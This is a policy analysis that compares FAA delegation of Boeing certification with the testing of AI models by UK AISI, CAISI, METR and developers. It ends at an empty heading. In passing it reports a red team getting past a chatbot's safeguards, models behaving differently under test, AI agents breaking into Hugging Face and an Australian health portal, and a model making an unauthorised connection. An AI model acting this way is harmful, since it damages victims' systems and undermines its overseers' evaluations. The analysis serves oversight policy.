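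The committee's report describes the main result inconsistently. It says in one place that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they had "perceived potential" undue pressure, which could include a manager's impatience that went no further. People who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to answer, and the survey doesn't show whether anyone approved something they would otherwise have rejected. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, emphasized that 97% understood how to report pressure, but 29% worried about what would happen to them if they did.

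FAA employees felt pressure too. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety branch between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 replied. In the part of the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons" (toy guns that fire foam darts). Only a quarter of the staff replied, and they did so after the crashes, so the results may overstate the pressure employees felt while certifying the MAX.

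FAA managers sometimes left a decision to Boeing even when their own engineers had spotted a danger. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told Congress that a colleague had proposed putting the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787 in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the idea and let Boeing's unit decide, and it concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded every 787, then required a steel container.

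Delegation can also weaken a regulator's expertise, because engineers learn by doing the work that the agency has given away. The review panel thought FAA engineers had been so little involved in certifying the MAX that they might have lacked the technical insight to judge whether it met the rules. The inspector general had already found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated units often turned up paperwork errors rather than safety risks. In 2017 three unions warned that later audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature missed during certification. The unions had members' jobs to protect, but their warning soon proved correct in the case of the MAX.

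### The case for keeping delegation

U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, cited this record to foreign regulators two months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Even the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, calls the agency's safety record excellent.

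Flying can therefore be very safe even when certification is delegated. But Elwell's figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in an aircraft model the FAA had certified. The safety record also depends heavily on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it can't show how much certification contributed.

The other defence is that the government could not replace what it delegates. View from the Wing puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, though it gives no source. This comparison overstates the task, because the FAA would have to replace only Boeing's 1,500 delegated staff, many of whom also do other work for the company, not all its engineers. The FDA's drug-review programme uses more than three times that many people. Company fees cover most of its cost, and aircraft manufacturers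 could pay for certification in the same way.

The manufacturer's knowledge would be harder to replace than its staff. The people best able to check a Boeing design already work at Boeing, and they would gradually lose touch with the design work if they moved to the government. Even a long government review can miss a problem. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that the FAA had spent 200,000 hours certifying the plane, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person, and the battery problem still went undetected.

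### The reform law of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in which it kept delegation but tried to give the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must now tell the agency about safety-critical features, including any system that can move the controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS can. From 2022 the FAA also had to approve new members of delegated units. Boeing had previously appointed the members of its unit itself.

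To protect staff who object, the Act made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with delegated employees' work for the FAA, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. This went further than a 2015 settlement in which Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of its unit would not advocate for the company. By February 2024, Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced the risk of retaliation, but an expert panel required by the Act reported that month that staff could still suffer it, particularly over pay and the order of furloughs. A ban on interference can't remove this risk altogether while the manufacturer sets evaluators' salaries.

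The Act also provides for FAA safety advisers who stay in contact with members of the unit. Such direct contact might have brought the questions about MCAS to the agency in 2016. It is useful in any in-house evaluation, including AI companies' internal testing, because when employees have to report through a manager, the manager can withhold their concerns.

Certification by a manufacturer's own staff depends on a regulator willing to act on what it is told. After the MAX crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, as part of the work to return the plane to service. Senate Commerce Committee staff, drawing on whistleblowers, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

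### Who signs for a finished aircraft

The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in November 2019, and for new 787s, which had production defects, in February 2022. Boeing's unit kept its other delegated functions. The authority it lost had little to do with MCAS, because an inspector who signs for a finished aircraft can confirm only that it matches the approved design, and both crashes resulted from the design itself.

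FAA officials tried to return the authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that they had based the 787 decision on three inspections.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA dropped its plan to let Boeing approve new MAXs itself again, limited production to 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories. FAA inspectors had already been approving every new MAX since 2019, but this did not prevent the accident. Checks during assembly are more likely to find a missing bolt, because the interior of a finished aircraft hides much of the work.

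From 29 September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported that after eight months the agency judged the two groups' findings on production quality comparable, and that Boeing regained full authority on 20 July 2026. The FAA told Congress that the review had shown "consistent production quality", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

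The trial was stronger evidence than the three inspections of 2023. It was weaker than Gujarat's surprise repeat readings because Boeing's inspectors and the government's signed for different aircraft. Similar results could mean that Boeing's inspectors were as strict as the government's or that both groups missed the same faults. Boeing's inspectors also knew that their authority depended on the outcome.

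The FAA will continue to inspect the production line and audit Boeing's work. Boeing still can't approve the designs of its next two models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own. But Boeing is increasing production, so its inspectors may face more of the schedule pressure that its delegated staff described in 2016.

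## National AI evaluators in Britain and the United States

The FAA employed its own aircraft engineers long before Boeing's staff took over most of the checks, but when AI risks became an urgent concern in 2023, most governments had hardly anyone who could test a dangerous model. Britain and the United States have since used public money to try to build that ability within government. Britain has made more progress, although it depends on American companies for the most capable models it tests.

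The British evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, or $88 million. The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth as much, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the United States. The gap between the two countries' spending may be smaller than these figures suggest, because CAISI's budget excludes any testing by American intelligence agencies and national laboratories.

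### Three years from the first money to Mythos

The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls them saying AI was developing faster than even they had expected, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express. In November 2023 he announced the institute, AISI, at a summit at Bletchley Park. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to the same month.

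| Date | Step | Time since the first money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government announces £100 million for the taskforce | |
| November 2023 | The institute opens and begins testing models | 7 months |
| May 2024 | The institute publishes its first test results | 13 months |
| April 2026 | The institute publishes findings on Anthropic's Mythos model | 36 months |

The taskforce's seven months was quick compared with the 33 months the boiler society in Mannheim took to hire its first engineer, but the taskforce had funding from the start, while the society first had to find paying members.

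In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers dated 15 April, warned business leaders that AI models were learning to do hacking work that had required rare expertise.

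An evaluator can work that fast only if it already has the tests. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A government that started hiring only when Anthropic made its announcement would have had no comparable test to run.

Early access gives evaluators more warning, but tests of an early version may understate what the finished model can do. The institute later reported a substantial gap between the abilities of the early version it first reviewed and those of the final one, according to thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

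### What Britain gets for its money

UK AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world dedicated to AI safety and security research. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Some of them form a red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The team recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team reports what it finds to the developer and can test again after the developer tries to fix the problems. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

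It also studies how well chatbots persuade people and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. It publishes research, but shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they trained their best models.

Apart from senior leaders, employees earn up to £145,000 a year. If all 100 earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The rest has to cover computing, research grants, overheads and other expenses. The institute could therefore afford to pay some people considerably more, and the limit on salaries reflects what a government is willing to pay its employees more than what the institute can afford.

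The government has increased the institute's funding as concern about AI has grown. By May 2026 it had backed the institute with £360 million. In its October budget it promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of the institute's spending at the present rate. The budget also set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

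techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had called for the extra money for the institute and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026). By contrast, Britain's boiler inspection companies lobbied against state inspection in 1869. A state boiler inspector would have taken their customers, whereas UK AISI charges developers nothing and can't stop them from releasing a model.

Developers also contribute directly to a related government project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and techUK says that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access. If provided in full, the companies' contribution will exceed the government's. Credits cost a developer less than cash because they are for its own product, and a dispute with the donor would be awkward for a project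 that relies on them. The credits are for biosecurity work, not UK AISI's budget, but the government may find it hard to keep its reliance on the companies' support separate from its evaluation of their models.

### CAISI's three heads in four months

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping to develop weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI's $10 million would pay about 50 people at the British institute's top salary, leaving nothing for computing.

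CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In spring 2026 Collin Burns left the job in under a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI.

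Fall had spent most of his career running government science programmes at agencies including the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's claim that everybody had understood his appointment to be temporary. If so, his departure was less surprising, but CAISI had been without a permanent director since Burns left.

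Britain's institute changed leaders in 2026 too. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. But Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stayed and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI's testers may also have carried on as before, since they can run tests while the top post is vacant. But a vacancy makes it harder to plan several years ahead or to persuade a candidate to turn down a company's job offer.

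It is also unclear how much authority CAISI has within the American government. According to thezvi, by May the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model and fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's request to delay British access to new models. In October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Task Force.

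In a letter to Clayton published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators asked his task force to bring together AI developers, security companies and federal agencies, including NIST, to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wanted NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to develop evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools, which would give it a technical role in a programme led by an intelligence official.

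Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, he and Representative Lori Trahan have also introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A permanent CAISI would be harder for a later administration to close, but it could still go months without a director or enough money.

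### Pay, security clearances and access

More money would help CAISI, but the British institute's experience suggests that a national evaluator also needs things that a larger budget can't guarantee.

Many of the institute's employees turned down AI company pay packages worth millions of dollars. Paying 100 people even $1 million each would cost $100 million, more than the institute's whole budget. It therefore recruits people who want to do the work for reasons other than pay, and some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. This approach seems to have worked well so far, but people on a tour of duty expect to leave, and they take what they have learned with them.

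Some of the work also requires a security clearance. Stein and colleagues recommend one for anyone who examines the inner workings of highly capable models, because an evaluation that finds a way to misuse a model could help someone misuse it. A government can grant clearances more easily than a private evaluator can obtain them, but it still has to vet every candidate. UK AISI recruits partly from the intelligence agencies, whose staff know how to handle secrets.

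Access has been the least secure of the three. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

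Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

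That reason is serious. If a model can find unknown flaws in American computer systems, the United States has an interest in fixing them before anyone else, even an ally, can use the model. A senior official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The institute had tested Mythos in April and Astra before its release, so the policy must have left room for British tests once the Americans had finished theirs. But a delay of even a few weeks can push a test past the release date.

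In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The extra £120 million will pay for more testers and better tests, but it does not give them a right to access models.

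A law might give British testers early access to AI models. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a Commons committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, or whether it was considering statutory requirements. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if Washington told a company to wait, the company could obey both governments by releasing its model later in Britain, which would hurt British customers and still not give testers early access. A law would be more useful against a developer that was simply reluctant to cooperate.

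### Hiring from AI companies

An evaluator that recruits from AI companies gets people who know how developers build and test models. That knowledge is especially useful to UK AISI, because developers don't tell it how they train their models. FAA engineers who had taken little part in certifying the 737 MAX may have lacked the insight to judge the aircraft. A government that refused to hire anyone with company experience could likewise lack the insight to judge AI models.

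People also gain relevant skills outside the companies. Davies joined the institute after studying at Harvard, and Beaumont joined from GCHQ. The institute hasn't shown that former company employees find more dangers than its other staff, so the case for hiring them rests on what they are likely to know.

People from the technology industry can also bring conflicts of interest, and the remedy depends on the kind of conflict. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped found UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, which removed his financial interest in the institute's findings while letting the institute keep his knowledge. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, so an investor who kept £10,000 of shares over that period could have more than £2 million, before allowing for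 dilution by new shares. Hogarth said the decision was not trivial for someone with a mortgage.

Past employment is harder to deal with than a financial holding, which an official can sell. Burns might have been too lenient with Anthropic, or rivals might have feared that he would favour it. He might equally have been harder on it, since he knew where to look. His time as director ended before he could show how he would treat the company. CAISI could have kept him as director and given decisions about Anthropic to somebody else, but there are so few leading developers that he would then have had to stay out of a large part of its work.

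The hope of a future job at a developer can also sway staff who have never worked for one. Some British politicians already worry about people leaving government for other jobs. In its letter, the Commons committee expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. Requiring former staff to wait before joining a developer would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the institute's salaries even less attractive.

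On balance, governments should hire evaluators from AI companies. Rules on share ownership and on who handles which evaluation can limit conflicts of interest, but they can't make up for a lack of expertise.

### Hundreds of staff, or contractors

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, based on staffing at regulators in other industries. They counted the US staff who audit products such as aircraft and medical software, then scaled the numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024. They found that public bodies had more staff where risks were high and a few firms dominated the market, as in AI.

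They acknowledge the method's obvious weakness, which is that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. If one developer doubles its sales of the same model, there is still only one model to test. But they estimate that some audits could need up to a dozen people to collect evidence on a single threat. With teams of that size, UK AISI's entire staff, including its managers, would make about eight teams. INPO's permanent staff is about three times as large as UK AISI's entire staff.

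A government can instead contract the work out, as it does when it hires an engineering firm to inspect bridges. Contractors can pay their employees more than the civil service allows, and the government can end the contract when it no longer needs the work.

Stein and colleagues would let private firms check how a developer manages risk, carry out most security audits and run standard tests that don't require seeing a model's inner workings, with the government overseeing the auditors. They would keep public bodies directly involved where the risks are critical or the evaluation needs deep access or sensitive information. Public bodies could appoint outside experts for that work, although tendering can be slow.

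The history of other industries suggests that a government should build its own expertise before it contracts out much of its evaluation work. In fields such as aviation and the life sciences, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write more standardized guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. AI evaluation has few settled methods, so a government that hired contractors now would have to let them decide what counts as a good test.

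A government may also want to check a claim made by a company with a commercial interest in it. The senators' letter to Clayton cites a security test in which researchers at Cohere found that Qwen, a Chinese model, had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The letter acknowledges that this doesn't establish malicious intent. Cohere sells its own AI models, so a government that acts on the finding should be able to repeat the test.

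People can support a national evaluator without being pessimistic about AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but still want the American government to better understand AI that automates AI research. They chose measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks proved unlikely.

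A sensible approach for a country the size of Britain or the United States is to employ enough public staff to test the most dangerous abilities itself and to hire contractors for the rest. By Stein and colleagues' estimate, Britain's public staff is still somewhat small. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is almost certainly too small to employ the number they recommend, though the US government has much better access to the models than Britain's does.

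### Countries without a large evaluator

A small country can't easily afford £66 million a year and may have no AI developer to ask for access, but it still faces the risks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and officials disclosed the breach that September.

Australia had already decided to build its own evaluator. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its institute in 2026. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies. UK AISI agreed to work more closely with the Australian institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. It has also made some of its testing software public, so new institutes don't have to write all their own.

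Several of these bodies belong to an international network whose members have tested models together. Joint tests let small institutes learn from larger ones and contribute something the larger ones may lack, such as testers who speak the local language. They do not give every member the access to unreleased models that Britain has negotiated with developers.

A country can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without asking the developer. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Tests of open models can therefore give a country some idea of what the best closed models could do a few months earlier. This information comes late for defenders, but the tests also cover the models that attackers can use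 without a company monitoring them.

The cheapest option for other countries is to rely on British or American results. Dozens of countries repeating the same test would waste scarce experts' time, and a country with few specialists might do it badly. But the country doing the testing can withhold the results. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, sometimes with good reason, because it describes how to misuse a model. The United States could share results with some allies and not others, or demand something in return. Britain can't pass on findings about a model it has not been allowed to test, so a country that relies on Britain also depends on the United States. A small team of its own would at least help it understand the results it receives and notice what is missing.

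On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, to try to make more of this information public. They included heads of government, researchers and leaders of AI companies. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers.

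Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

A directory would be most valuable to countries that can't run the tests themselves. But the information they most need, such as whether a model can break into a bank or help somebody make a pathogen, is the information developers and governments are most likely to call sensitive. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, so a company that publishes little will lose only some goodwill.

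The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting remotely and offered UK AISI's expertise, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). He wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to advance international standards for it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could choose different ways to oversee AI. Burnham may find it harder to persuade Trump, who in September dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

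## AI companies' own tests and the charity-funded evaluators

Developers do most of the testing of AI models themselves, and governments do only a small part. Developers describe many of their tests in system cards, which they publish with new models to explain each model's abilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matched every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders contributed about 166, or roughly two per card.

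The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from a developer they help to evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments provides most of their funding. The funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, but that doesn't prove bias, since few donors may be interested in such a new field. One donor's change of mind could still weaken several evaluators at once.

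The 68% is a share of the tests that developers chose to mention, and a quick run of a standard test counts as much as a long investigation. Leicht points out that developers can promote the outside findings that suit them by deciding who gets access and choosing what to feature in a system card.

The study could also trace only the money that evaluators and funders disclose. An anonymous gift or a donor's shares in a developer may not appear in any public record. Evaluators would be less independent than they look if developers were paying them without disclosing it, and their funding would be less concentrated than it appears if other charities had made undisclosed gifts.

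### The case for testing in-house

A developer's own testers can see how the company trained a model, try unfinished versions and question the people who built it. METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. When it first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training and safeguards. This is a good reason to have an in-house team, but a weaker reason to rely on that team alone, because the developer decides how much an outsider may see.

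In-house testing is also faster. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before they decide whether to release it. A developer's own staff can repeat that cycle more often than outsiders who first need a contract and an account. But outsiders may think of tests that the staff did not. Speed matters less for the final decision, when the in-house testers' employer may want to release the model, as Boeing wanted the 737 MAX certified.

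Developers have secrets to protect too, and any outsider with access could leak them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's prompts, and Google DeepMind researchers expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Both sides can reduce the risk of exposing secrets, but neither can eliminate it.

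Secrecy rules can also keep a tester's concerns inside the company. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and in-house testers are less useful to the public if they fear speaking up.

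### Zuckerberg's argument from responsibility

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that each company should take responsibility for its own product. In September 2026 he rejected calls for developers to coordinate a slowdown, three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed one. According to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, he expects a company that neglects alignment (whether a model does what people intend) to lose customers, and he says a company whose model causes harm would face "significant" liability. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve security without asking rivals to wait. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By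 Early 2027* (2026).

The Muse delay is evidence that a company can slow down on its own. Competition is a less reliable incentive because it rewards companies for models that please their users, and an agent that helps a criminal can please its user while harming someone else. Companies can be held liable for some of that harm, but only after it happens. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by American states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but if the states were right, the threat of liability had not prevented the harm.

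Zuckerberg has a stronger case against coordination itself. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree on a slower pace, but such an agreement could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. But companies can share an evaluator without agreeing on how fast to work, as American nuclear utilities do.

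Zuckerberg called outside evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. His position leaves each company free to choose its evaluators and decide what to do with their findings. Shakeel Hashim objects to that freedom in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. He allows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe to release, but argues that no frontier developer should make that decision.

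### METR's origin and funding

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it. She set up a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. The team became independent in December 2023 and took the name METR.

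METR later said that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in those early tests. It worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR now publishes its assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one of them, a 2026 report on the risk of AI agents acting beyond their developers' control.

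METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its money comes from donations, and its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some public money comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Under an earlier, less strict policy, Barnes said METR was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

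METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. It was still seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That total is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure, because a commitment can cover several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that donors will make new commitments of the same size every six months.

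Even so, METR has become well funded for its number of employees. The new commitments are worth about four fifths of the British institute's annual budget, though METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and the institute has about 100.

### Free access to models

Because METR refuses fees, it can't lose a paying client over a harsh report, but it still needs the companies' models. The companies give it what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and developers normally charge for them. METR uses the free tokens for its evaluations and for other research and engineering, so the companies it assesses subsidise some of its everyday work.

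Now that METR has more money, it could buy tokens for models already on sale, but it still needs a developer's permission to access unreleased models or internal documents. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of AI models and their risks, and labels 19 of them partnerships with companies. METR carried out the other three without any company's involvement, and they all cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

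METR could therefore survive without free tokens, but it would lose much of its most important work if American developers stopped cooperating. This gives it a reason to avoid upsetting them even though they don't pay it, and more donations can't remove that reason.

### Staff who come from the companies or may join them

Evaluators recruit from AI companies for the same reasons governments do. METR's recent recruits include Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Former employees may still have friends at their old company or shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time.

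METR discloses possible conflicts of interest using a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation is employed at the same time by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

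Bak-Coleman gives examples of both gaps. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to METR's 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his recent job there. In another METR assessment, of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR appears to have disclosed those talks elsewhere in the assessment, since Bak-Coleman cites its disclosure section as the source.

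Disclosing job talks is better than keeping them quiet, but readers still have to guess how much the talks affected the evaluator's judgement. A simpler rule would be to take anyone discussing a job with a developer off that developer's evaluation. This would be inconvenient for an organisation of METR's size, but much less so than refusing to hire anybody with industry experience.

### Donors with related interests or views

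Some donors to AI evaluation may also own part of an AI company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator funded by their charity published a damaging report, so the evaluator may feel some pressure even without hearing from the donor.

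In a widely read post, the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of this kind. He claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped to fund the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which in turn supported METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said they had not gone to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without naming their donors. METR could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking those donors to disclose their shares in AI companies.

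Donors' beliefs can matter as much as their investments. Several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into the risks of advanced AI. Such a donor has no obvious wish to protect a developer, but may prefer to fund research on losing control of AI rather than on topics such as discrimination or unemployment. The vehicle industry and the Environmental Protection Agency may influence the Health Effects Institute's choice of topics in the same way. METR also has support from broader foundations such as Pew and Packard, which reduces its reliance on donors with one set of views.

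Donors' beliefs could also push findings in the opposite direction from their shareholdings. An investor in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report on the company, but a donor who believes that AI threatens humanity might prefer a frightening one. These pressures do not necessarily cancel out. Leicht thinks alarming results can also help developers, because a model that can plan a deception or a cyberattack sounds very capable.

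### Whether METR can be called independent

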